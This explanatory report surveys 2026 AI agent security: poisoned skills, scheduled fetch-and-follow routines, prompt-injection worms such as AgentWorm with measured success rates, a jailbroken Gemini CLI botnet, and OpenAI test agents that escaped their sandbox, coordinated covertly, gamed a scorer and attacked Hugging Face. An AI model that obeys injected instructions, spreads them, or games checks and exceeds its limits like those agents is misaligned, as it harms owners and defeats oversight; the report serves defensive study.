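An attacker can use shared services without breaking into them. SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered* describes a skill found by researchers at Straiker, an AI security company. The skill's publisher put it on ClawHub and promoted it on Moltbook. Agents that installed it stored the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency wallets in plain text and bought worthless tokens.

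### Instructions on a schedule

Moltbook's skill file also contained instructions for agents to add an entry to their heartbeat file, the checklist for OpenClaw's scheduled turns. Under this entry, if at least four hours had passed since an agent's last visit, it should fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook and follow it. Willison (2026) reproduced these lines on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, and ClawHub's *Moltbook* contains the same ones.

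The routine was optional. Glama's *Moltbook* calls it a gentle reminder, and it isn't known how many agents adopted it. Its instructions to check the feed, reply to others and occasionally post were harmless in themselves.

The arrangement nevertheless works much like command and control. Many bots contact a server at regular intervals, collect their orders and carry them out. Because the bot makes the connection, this works from behind a home router that blocks all incoming traffic. The server's operator can give every bot a new order by changing one file. The same is true of an agent that visits Moltbook every four hours. The owner approved the routine when the agent joined, but nobody asks them to approve later versions of the page.

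The owners of these agents chose to join, and the model may refuse an instruction that looks harmful, whereas an ordinary bot carries out any instruction it receives. Neither difference helps much if the site changes hands or an intruder gains control of the instruction page. Willison named both dangers when he described the mechanism as "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours". Wiz demonstrated control over Moltbook's posts but did not report being able to change the instruction page, so the January exposure may not have extended to the routine. It would still have affected agents on the schedule, because the routine sent them to read the feed.

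Other services have copied the idea. ClawHub's audit of *ClawSwarm*, a skill for a coordination network, describes a check every 30 minutes and advises owners to treat what comes back as untrusted. VirusTotal found a skill for a "collective consciousness" of agents that contacted its site every four hours. It called the site a command-and-control server, even though the project looked like art or a social experiment. The skill also contained instructions for agents to recruit others, and instructions like that can start a worm.

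One skill listed on Molt Directory has the agent compare its copy of the skill with the version on the publisher's website every four hours and reinstall it if the website's is newer. This makes the website an update server, so one bad release could reach every agent with this routine within hours. No registry would scan the files, because they don't come from one.

### What a registry can do about it

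ClawHub first responded by removing skills by hand and letting users report them. It automatically hid any skill that three people reported. This is quick and needs no analysis, but people have to notice the problem first. An attacker with three accounts might also be able to hide an honest competitor's skill.

**Publisher identity.** If ClawHub had required publishers to prove who they were, ClawHavoc would have been harder to carry out, because the attackers would have needed a new identity after each ban. Even a limit on uploads would have stopped one account from publishing 354 skills in a day. But an attacker can steal an honest publisher's account, and a verified publisher can still be dishonest. Since June 2026, every ClawHub skill has come with a Skill Card, a record of its publisher, origin, abilities and scan results that ClawHub checks itself. The card tells the bookkeeper which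 account published a skill, but that helps mainly if the bookkeeper has some reason to trust the account.

**Signing.** A publisher can sign a package with a private key so the owner's software can detect any later change. This protects against an intruder who alters files at the registry or on the way to the owner. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42428* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.8 could install plugin packages from ClawHub without enforcing integrity checks, a simpler form of this protection. Signing would have done little against ClawHavoc, because the attackers could have signed their own skills. It also doesn't cover a page that the agent fetches after installation, unless somebody signs that page too.

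In February, ClawHub began submitting every skill to VirusTotal, which compares it with known malware and has a language model summarise what the package does. ClawHub blocks skills judged malicious, labels suspicious ones with a warning and rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged at the time that a skill with harmful instructions in plain language won't match a virus signature.

Registries' security checks have had mixed results. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a new detector on about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and a manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already claimed to run security checks, ClawHub among them. The platforms had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper appeared in March. On 17 May, an account published two skills that used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc,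 but with a new server and different malware. Unit 42 reports that ClawHub's automated audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other.

ClawHub uses an AI agent to review skills before publication. Koi considered manual review hopeless for a registry of more than 2,000 skills, and ClawHub now processes thousands of publications a day. The agent weighs the results of three scanners, including one from Nvidia added in June, along with the skill's origin and history. Of the 67,453 skills whose outcomes OpenClaw published, the agent judged 206 malicious and 25,504 (38%) suspicious. Most owners will learn to ignore a warning that appears on so many skills.

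The three scanners rarely agreed, and all of them flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while the Nvidia scanner, which is designed to find risky agent behaviour, flagged 14. VirusTotal's share of nearly three quarters may not be its true detection rate, because the reviewer saw its result before reaching a verdict, and the 206 don't include any malicious skills that the whole process missed.

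Review also covers only what the publisher submits. The reviewer could find nothing wrong with a skill that fetches a list of products, and the publisher could change the list the next day. Daily rescans would miss the change because the package would be the same. A registry could close this gap by refusing skills that tell agents to follow remote instructions, but this would exclude Moltbook and many honest services. ClawHub instead marks Moltbook's skill as suspicious and leaves it available.

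**Removal.** Taking down a skill protects only people who haven't installed it. Owners who had already installed a ClawHavoc skill had to find out some other way. Copies also remained available after ClawHub withdrew the skills. Trend Micro found them on two other registries and in ClawHub's own public code archive. Koi offers a tool that checks installed skills against its list of malicious ones, but the tool is itself a skill on ClawHub, where Koi later found malware disguised as security scanners.

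## Can one message infect a whole network of agents?

A malicious skill or a hijacked website affects only the nodes that come to it. A worm can spread further because each agent it infects passes it on to others. An early example is Morris II, which Cohen and colleagues presented in 2025 and tested on simple AI email assistants. It copied itself into emails that the assistants stored and later drew on when writing new ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, it never gained lasting control of an assistant.

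AgentWorm, which Zhang and colleagues built and tested in early 2026, gains that control. It targets OpenClaw, and the attacker only has to get text into a channel that the victim's agent reads. No software flaw or password is needed. The attack has three phases: persistence, execution and propagation. Suppose the worm has already infected the client's agent in the bookkeeper's Telegram group.

1. The client's agent posts a helpful-sounding message asking the bookkeeper's agent to add some setup steps to its operating rules. The bookkeeper's agent takes this for a routine update and edits the workspace file that holds the rules. The edit adds a task for the start of every session. It also adds a rule to send the same setup steps to others whenever someone posts in the group.
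2. The next time the agent starts, the altered file loads as usual. The model can't tell the worm's lines from the bookkeeper's, so it carries out the task with whatever tools the agent has.
3. When another agent joins the group, the bookkeeper's agent follows its new rule and sends the steps to the newcomer. The cycle then starts again.

In one run the researchers recorded, the second agent was trying to recruit a third less than two minutes after the first had contacted it. The second agent's model showed no obvious malfunction. It concluded that it should update its rules because another agent had requested it, and nothing in the software indicated that the other agent lacked the authority to make that request.

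### How often the attack worked

The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw on one computer with default settings, and a relay program stood in for the group chat. They tested five language models, three routes of infection and three payloads (the harmful tasks the worm carries). They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

On the web route, the infected agent posts a link to a page that contains the instructions. On the skill route, it recommends a malicious skill whose setup changes the victim's workspace file. On the direct route, it writes the instructions into the chat. One payload collected information about the machine, another wasted the machine's computing power, and a third fetched new commands from a web address, which would turn the infected agents into a botnet controlled from one page.

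A trial counted as a success only if all three phases of the attack worked. The researchers first searched the victim's workspace file for the worm's text. They then restarted the agent and looked for a file that the payload leaves on disk. Finally, they sent a harmless message in a new chat and checked whether the reply contained the worm. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web route | Skill route | Direct route | All routes |
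|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Some models resisted much better than others, but attacks succeeded in 40% of trials even against Kimi-K2.5. GLM-5 usually resisted attacks through links and chat messages but followed the malicious skill 90% of the time. Models may follow a skill's setup procedure more readily because doing so is a normal part of installing it.

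The 82% figure for the skill route may overstate the danger somewhat. Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of their test. If the victim already had the skill, the trial didn't measure how often one agent can persuade another to install it.

The paper also concludes that success doesn't depend on the payload, which seems too strong. The overall success rates were 69% for collecting information, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for fetching orders. But for GLM-5 on the direct route, they ranged from 62% for collecting information down to 16% for fetching orders. Building a botnet would therefore be harder with some models than the averages suggest.

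Repeated attempts at persuasion also helped the worm spread. An infected agent had up to eight turns to persuade its target, and if that failed, it could start again up to twice with a new approach. The first attempt succeeded in 22% of trials with Kimi-K2.5 and 54% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Further attempts raised these rates to 40% and 78%. The rate for GLM-5 rose least, from 48% to 56%.

### Why some copies fade

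The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, where a hop is one agent infecting the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops on the skill route, 4.1 on the web route and 3.0 on the direct route. The test stopped at five hops, so the longest chains might have continued.

On the web and skill routes, every victim downloads the same file, so the instructions don't degrade as the worm spreads. On the direct route, each infected agent's model has to write out the instructions itself, and language models tend to rephrase. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the directions for changing the file became vaguer. To counter this, the infected agent asks its victim to paste back the changed file, compares it word by word with the original and sends corrections. Even so, the success rate per hop was 74%, compared with 96% on the skill route.

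An attacker may be able to prevent this fading. Zha and Wang used three language models to search for wording that survives retelling. One model proposed a text, another summarised or paraphrased it as a busy agent might, and a third judged whether the result would still spread. The resulting texts kept their purpose better than ordinary ones, although the paper gives no rates.

Later tests suggest that a worm can become more infectious as agents copy it. *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Xakep, describes a study by researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university. They passed four harmful instructions along chains of 20 agents modelled on OpenClaw. At each step they deleted every file except the one that holds the agent's persona, so an instruction could survive only if the agent had copied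 it there. All four reached the end of the chain. Some changed along the way, and the changed versions infected new agents more often than the originals did.

The two results are compatible. AgentWorm's direct route works only if the next agent makes a precise edit, and vague wording can prevent that. A looser instruction may still work after being reworded, and a chain continues only through versions that agents still copy.

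### Spreading without symptoms

An agent can pass on the worm without running its payload. The startup task that runs the payload and the group-chat rule that spreads the worm are separate entries in the workspace file, and the model may refuse one while following the other. Kimi-K2.5 accepted the change to its file in 65% of trials and spread the worm in 55%, but it ran the payload in only 48%. It often recognised a suspicious command at startup and blocked it.

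Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. If the bookkeeper's agent were one, the bookkeeper would see no strange processes or missing files. The only sign might be an extra paragraph in the agent's messages to the group. A rule that forbids the agent to run commands also fails to stop the spread, because it blocks only the payload. In the paper's tests, only sandboxing all the agent's tools reduced every phase to zero.

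The infection also survives restarts. In all 90 further trials, the worm's text was still in the workspace file after five restarts. These trials and the chains above apparently used Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the least resistant one. In the Anthropic and EPFL study, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the instruction in its own persona file, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to.

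### How far an outbreak would go

To estimate how the worm would spread through a network of 40,000 agents, Zhang and colleagues use a standard model from epidemiology in which infected individuals recover but can be reinfected. In each cycle of interaction, an infected agent contacts k peers, each contact with a healthy agent infects it with probability s, and owners clean up a share g of the infected agents.

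Early in an outbreak, almost every peer is healthy, so with k = 5 and s = 0.40 (the rate for Kimi-K2.5), 100 infected agents infect another 200 in one cycle, for a total of 300. If owners then clean up 5% of them, 285 remain, and if they clean up half, 150 remain, so the outbreak grows in both cases.

It slows down as healthy agents become scarce. The paper converts the two processes into continuous rates, ln(1 + ks) for infection and −ln(1 − g) for cleanup. When a share I of the network is infected, only 1 − I of the contacts are with healthy agents. New infections and cleanups therefore balance when

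ln(1 + ks) × (1 − I) = −ln(1 − g),

which gives the share at which the outbreak settles:

I = 1 − [−ln(1 − g)] / ln(1 + ks).

For k = 5, s = 0.40 and g = 0.05, the infection rate is ln 3, or 1.099, and the cleanup rate is 0.051. The ratio of cleanup to infection is 0.047, so the outbreak settles with about 95% of agents infected. If owners clean up half the infected agents each cycle, the cleanup rate rises to 0.693 and the infected share falls to about 37%.

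| Peers per cycle (k) | Success rate (s) | Cleaned up per cycle (g) | Infected share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 (Minimax-M2.5) | 5% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.84 (Minimax-M2.5) | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.63 (all models) | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.63 (all models) | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, 100 infected agents infect 63 others, and cleaning up half of the 163 leaves about 82. The number falls every cycle until the outbreak is over. In general, an outbreak dies out if (1 + ks) × (1 − g) is less than 1. With five peers per cycle and Kimi-K2.5's success rate, owners would have to clean up more than two thirds of the infected agents each cycle to end the outbreak.

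That would be very hard in a federated network, where each owner has to notice and deal with the infection separately. Reducing contact between agents could work better. The table shows that when half the infected agents are cleaned up in each cycle, going from five peers to one can prevent a lasting outbreak.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The formula's results depend on k, the number of peers an agent meets per cycle, which nobody has measured. Zhang and colleagues call five conservative, but many personal agents may never meet another agent. They project that Minimax-M2.5 agents would approach the final level in seven or eight cycles, but don't say how long a cycle lasts, so this could take an afternoon or several months.

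The prediction of a lasting outbreak is not very sensitive to k. With a success rate of 63% and only 5% of infections cleaned up per cycle, the outbreak would grow even if an agent met a new peer just once every ten cycles, though it would grow much more slowly and the final share of infected agents would be smaller. The prediction depends more on slow cleanup, which is probably a fair assumption for owners who rarely read their agents' workspace files.

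The formula also treats every agent as equally likely to meet every other, but real agents belong to particular groups. The bookkeeper's agent might share a chat with two clients, while another agent belongs to 50 communities. Grouping usually slows an outbreak, because members of a small group keep meeting agents that are already infected. But links between groups can sustain an outbreak that would die out in each group separately.

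A worm can spread through a network with two kinds of agents even if neither kind could sustain it alone. Matsuoka (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Suppose 100 infected well-connected agents infect 75 more of their own kind and 40 isolated ones, while 100 infected isolated agents infect 45 more of their own kind and 55 well-connected ones. Within either group alone, the worm would die out, because every 100 infections lead to only 75 or 45 more. But when the groups can infect each other, an outbreak that starts with 100 well-connected agents causes 115, 126 and 138 new infections in the next three rounds. An owner who keeps an agent fairly isolated but lets it read what busier agents produce could therefore help sustain the worm.

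The success rates come from conditions that favour the worm in some respects. They count repeated attempts, so each "contact" in the formula may stand for a conversation of up to 24 turns. If an infected agent got only one attempt, Kimi-K2.5's rate would be 22%, and with half of infections cleaned up in each cycle, the final share of infected agents would be about 7% instead of 37%. But the rates leave out asymptomatic carriers, because a trial counted as a failure if the payload didn't run. Kimi-K2.5 spread the worm in 55% of trials, and using that rate would raise the final share from 37% to about 48%.

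The test chat was also quiet. In a real group, the model would have other messages to process, and a person might ask why an agent is telling others to edit their files. Messaging services may also shorten or block long messages. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop. However, they used fixed templates for the attack messages and didn't test which parts of the wording mattered, so a better-written worm might do better than theirs.

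The five models the researchers tested were in use in early 2026, but none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Newer or more capable models aren't necessarily safer. According to Xakep, the Anthropic and EPFL researchers found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance. In a simulated coding team, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both ignored an instruction promoting the superiority of AI, while Gemini 3 Flash adopted it. In the chain modelled on OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 was as vulnerable as Haiku 4.5.

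The agents' setup also made a difference. Those with an empty persona file were the easiest to infect. Agents with a queue of coding tasks spread the instructions less often, as did agents that knew they shared a network with other AI agents. A one-paragraph warning about such attacks nearly stopped the spread. An owner therefore can't assume that an attack's success rate against a model in one setup will hold in another.

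### Crossing to other agent software

A worm that worked only on OpenClaw couldn't infect agents running other software, so Zhang and colleagues adapted theirs to Hermes Agent, a separate program from Nous Research. Hermes checks new skills against more than 65 rules and blocked the original payloads every time. It also loads only a short description of each skill at startup, so the harmful part stays out of the model's context until the skill becomes relevant to a conversation.

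The adapted worm avoided the forbidden patterns and hid its self-spreading instructions in ordinary prose, which the scanner did not flag. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5. All the trials used the skill route. The researchers excluded the web route because Hermes blocks addresses on private networks. A real attacker could host the page on a public address, so Hermes may still be vulnerable to that route.

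The corresponding figure for OpenClaw is 91%, which suggests that the two barriers helped. However, the OpenClaw row of the paper's comparison table mixes two sets of results. The 91% is for the skill route, but the three phase rates beside it (96%, 89% and 95%) are averages over all routes. A trial must succeed in every phase to succeed overall, so an overall rate of 91% is impossible with a phase rate of 89%. The correct phase rates for the skill route on OpenClaw are 97%, 94% and 97%, compared with 77%, 67% and 78% on Hermes.

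Zha and Wang got one worm to spread between different agent frameworks. They tested three open-source frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. The worm writes itself into the task list for an agent's scheduled turns. At the next turn, the agent follows the worm's instructions and posts them to a shared channel, where an agent running on another framework picks them up. After the first message, the worm spread without any human action. Its speed depends mainly on how often the agents check their task lists.

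The worm completed a chain of three infections within each framework and another across frameworks, without being modified for the new software. It also spread from an agent that could only handle files and messages to one that could run commands. Restricting the bookkeeper's agent would therefore not protect a more powerful agent in the same channel.

These results show that such a chain is possible, but not how likely it is. The paper mostly marks each test as passed or failed. It reports 100% compliance for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but not the number of trials.

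Zha and Wang also wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for files whose text later reaches the model. It found 31 across the three frameworks. The text of 26 of them enters the same part of the context as the user's own requests, and models followed instructions placed there more often than instructions placed among their standing instructions. Protecting only the files that hold the agent's identity and rules may therefore leave more dangerous files, such as the task list, exposed.

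### A test among agents that already knew each other

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had already been interacting for weeks, whereas the researchers in all the experiments above set up agents for the purpose. Each agent on the platform represented a person and woke every few minutes to post, send messages or trade. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models.

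In a message describing a relay game, the researchers asked one agent to send back its owner's private wallet data, pick another agent from the directory and forward the same request. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each gave up its owner's data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. By the time the agents reached their action limits, they had made over 100 language model calls at their owners' expense.

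This worm was much simpler than AgentWorm. The agents only forwarded a request, and Microsoft doesn't describe any change to their files, so the activity ended when they reached their limits. The test shows that agents with a history and a reputation can still fall for such a message, but the test group had only six agents, so it doesn't show that the message would have reached the others on the platform.

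In a separate attack on the same platform, one agent did add an attacker's text to its standing instructions. The attacker controlled three accounts that had told the agent about a fake audit and vouched for one another. An attacker could use this trick in a worm, since several infected agents in a group could confirm each other's requests.

Microsoft also saw resistance spread. After the attacks set off a discussion, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later repeated its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. The epidemic formula does not account for this, because it assumes an agent is as easy to infect after cleanup as before. If warnings travel through the same channels as the worm, real outbreaks might end sooner than the formula predicts. However, only a few agents developed this resistance, and an attacker could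 presumably spread false warnings the same way.

In an earlier Microsoft Research experiment with a simulated marketplace, prompt injection worked well on smaller models such as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. But the setting can matter a lot, and a model that resists injection in this marketplace may not resist it from agents it has dealt with for weeks.

### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

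As of late September 2026, there appears to be no public report of a message worm spreading among the agents of real, unsuspecting owners. The evidence consists of laboratory tests and demonstrations.

Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes a worm that Håkon Måløy demonstrated on a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The document contains instructions in tiny white text that a reader can't see but Copilot can process. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, but two attempts at a fix had failed by the time Måløy published his findings. A person has to reuse an infected document at every hop, so this worm would spread more slowly than one that moves between agents by itself.

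Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal system for finding weaknesses, discovered similar attacks in tests, where agents copied injections into their own emails and files. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had seen no effects outside the simulation.

Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the scenario his paper analyses. Unlike a simple worm, that scenario requires a dormant instruction, a later trigger and large-scale destructive action, so a smaller outbreak could have happened without meeting his definition. The closest example on real registries is probably the "collective consciousness" skill that VirusTotal found, which contains instructions for agents to recruit others. Nobody has shown that any agent followed them.

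A small outbreak could easily go unreported. An agent that spreads the worm but otherwise works normally gives its owner little reason to check it, and the transcripts that would reveal the pattern are stored on many separate disks. A large outbreak would be harder to miss, because the worm has to post its instructions in channels that people also read.

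## How close is a botnet that runs itself?

Botnets already do much of their work without people. NadMesh, for example, uses ordinary scripts to find victims and to reinstall itself when an owner deletes it. But a person still has to handle unexpected problems, such as the blocked servers that PoeLLM's operator kept having to replace. A botnet that ran itself would need software to do this too, and language models are the obvious candidates. Four cases from 2026 show how close the models have come, from the first, in which a criminal gave every order, to the last, in which a group of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

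### A botnet run by request

In the spring of 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro ran a small botnet mostly by typing requests to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, which draws on logs of more than 200 sessions, describes how he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and got into the clinic's database. He asked which machines were online, or what files were on the doctor's computer, and Gemini sent the commands to the bots and reported the results.

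He got around Gemini's safety rules with a jailbreak, a text written to make a model ignore such rules. According to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure*, he kept it in Gemini's memory file, which loads at the start of every session. AgentWorm uses OpenClaw's workspace files in much the same way, though in the Gemini case the attacker owned the agent.

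Firewalls and antivirus programs had started to block the connection between the bots and their controller, so on 23 March bandcampro had Gemini write a description of the old setup and then told it, in one line, to study the migration. A new server was running six minutes later (the six minutes in TrendAI's title), and Gemini had fixed several errors without his help.

The bots took longer to reconnect, and none had done so when he came back from a break an hour and a half later. Gemini eventually found that their traffic was splitting between the old and new servers, and he shut down the old one as it instructed. By TrendAI's own timeline, all the bots were back two hours and forty minutes after he started.

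TrendAI credits the AI with 80% of the design work, 90% of the troubleshooting, and all the coding and running of commands. Bandcampro still chose the victims and the goals. TrendAI also found that he wrote only 11% of the text in the logs, but this is weak evidence of the AI's independence, because anyone who gives short orders to a model that writes long replies will write a small share of the text.

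The more worrying finding may be how little the attacker would need to start again. The jailbreak, a playbook for running the botnet and a guide to rebuilding the server fit into three text files totaling about 5 KB. He could send them to another criminal in a chat message. Defenders can still take down a server, but the files would help him replace it sooner.

The model also limited him. When he asked for a program that would spread through a network by itself, Gemini refused, and he moved on to other tasks. During an attempt to get into a company with stolen logins, the session grew so long that the model lost track of what it was doing. His wider campaign had modest results. TrendAI counts 29 cracked WordPress administrator accounts, one infiltrated company and one emptied cryptocurrency wallet.

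### An agent that borrows its model

Google could have cut bandcampro off at any time. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured an agent whose operators avoided that risk by running it on other people's models.

Symantec set up a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt. The prompt defined about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling a botnet.

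The agent works in the usual loop, but the model on the hijacked server chooses the next tool and the attackers' own software runs it against another victim. A directive that the operators called "Skynet" mode instructed the model to keep finding targets, infecting them and installing cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. If this worked as designed, a person would only have to set the goal and start the program.

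Nobody has shown that it did. The 100,000 steps are a limit in the instructions, and the honeypot did not execute the tools, so the capture is evidence of what the operators intended and how they designed the agent. The number of victims is unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of Symantec's 21 October report mentions more than 127,000 requests to the honeypot, but these came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from visitors looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys.

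The agent also might not stay on course for 100,000 steps. Gemini lost track of what it was doing in one long session, and the models on exposed home servers are probably weaker. Symantec's researchers were struck by the combination of known techniques, which lets a less skilled attacker run a broad campaign.

Other attackers have had the same idea. On 19 March, Zenity Labs recorded someone sending a set of 150 hacking tools to an Ollama server, and on 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. An owner can stop this by closing the server, but SentinelLABS's scans suggest that the attacker would have many others to switch to.

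### A worm that carries its own model

A hijacked server can disappear at any moment. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm that avoids this problem by installing a model on the machines it captures. Unlike worms made only of text, it can infect machines that don't run agents, because it breaks in through software flaws and weak settings.

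From an infected machine, the worm examines neighbouring machines and uses the model to plan a way into each one. If an attempt fails, the model revises the plan using the information gathered so far. After gaining full control of a machine, the worm copies itself there and starts an independent agent, which looks for further targets. If the new machine has a suitable graphics processor (GPU), the worm also installs the model on it. Copies on weaker devices send their queries to an infected machine with a GPU.

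The model has open weights, so anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a single GPU. Earlier researchers had dismissed such models as too weak for this kind of attack. Such models lose passwords they have already found, repeat failed attacks and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues built software around the model to compensate. It divides an attack into phases, combines the answers to several separate prompts before each decision, stores discoveries outside the model's context and supplies technical reference material when needed. The researchers conclude that small models mainly lacked information and could already reason well enough. They have withheld the code and parts of the method.

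The researchers ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time and without human guidance.

| Average per run | Result |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which the worm gained elevated access | 23.1 of 33 |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 of 33 |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 (at most 7) |

The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure appears to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities instead. The share of the network that received a copy, 61.8%, is correct.

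The researchers had put common vulnerabilities on every machine, whereas real networks have some well-maintained machines, so neither percentage shows how many machines the worm would capture on an ordinary network. The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. A criminal would presumably add some, which would make a real version harder to find.

The worm also used three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended. It read the advisories during the run and worked out how to exploit the vulnerabilities. Earlier worms came with a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by patching the flaws those attacks used. WannaCry caused worldwide disruption in 2017 even though a patch had been available for months. If a worm can turn an advisory into an attack within days, many owners will not patch in time.

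Running the model locally also changes who can stop the attack.

| Where the model runs | Example | Who can cut off the model |
|---|---|---|
| In a provider's data centre | Bandcampro's Gemini sessions | The provider, by refusing requests or closing the account |
| On a stranger's server, or through a stolen key | The Skynet agent | The server's owner, or the provider that issued the key |
| On a captured machine with its own copy | The adaptive worm | The owner of that machine, or whoever runs its network |

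A provider can act against a customer because every request passes through its computers. The adaptive worm sends its requests to a captured machine instead, so there is no account to close and no provider to block a request like the one Gemini turned down. The company that published the model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or add new refusals to them. Shutting down one captured machine doesn't stop the worm, because other captured machines with GPUs have their own copies of the model.

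This particularly concerns owners of local agents, because someone who bought a powerful graphics card to run Ollama at home has the hardware the worm needs to run its model. The bookkeeper's small computer probably couldn't run the model, but the worm could use it to reach other machines.

### A swarm that nobody sent

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, without a criminal directing them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws.

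Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises OpenAI's technical report and a separate investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and reduced some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), it ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

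All the agents could reach an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. They began leaving notes for one another there during training in May, and by the end of the month they had found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave notes there.

More than 50 agents found the new board within hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the number eventually reached roughly 1,200. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, shared tools and stolen credentials, and split large problems into smaller tasks. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board, and many of the agents that received them delegated parts of the work to others.

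Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had a method that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and about 700 agents joined it. No one had asked for the attack, although people had set the original task.

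METR's figure for the number of agents is fairly solid. OpenAI didn't give a number in its own report, but it told reporters that METR's was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Explanations of why the agents acted as they did are less certain. Three investigators had six days to review a huge volume of text, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis.

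OpenAI owned all of these agents, so they were not a federated network. It could read their logs, rebuild the service they had misused and switch them all off. The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers and used a computing budget that OpenAI supplied, so they were not a botnet in the usual sense. Rebuilding the service stopped them only briefly, and in a federated network nobody could have done even that for every node.

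### Amodei's warning and his critics

The intrusion did little economic damage, but it alarmed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) worries that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of this kind might be able to seize control of the whole internet and keep it through a lasting botnet. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

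This is weaker than a prediction. Amodei assumes a swarm that is more capable than OpenAI's and about as misaligned, meaning that it tends to pursue goals its developers did not intend. He gives no probability. He expects the capabilities so soon because, he says, AI has sped up its own development since about the summer. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and she isn't sure that there will be another warning. She has studied the logs, but her figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

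Critics point to more ordinary causes. In the Gulf News article *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University calls the sandboxes' security "extremely lax" and argues that the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames negligence.

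They are probably right about how the agents got out. OpenAI was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and agents had already misused the same service in May. If carelessness was the cause, more careful companies can make another escape less likely, but they may not be able to rule it out. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

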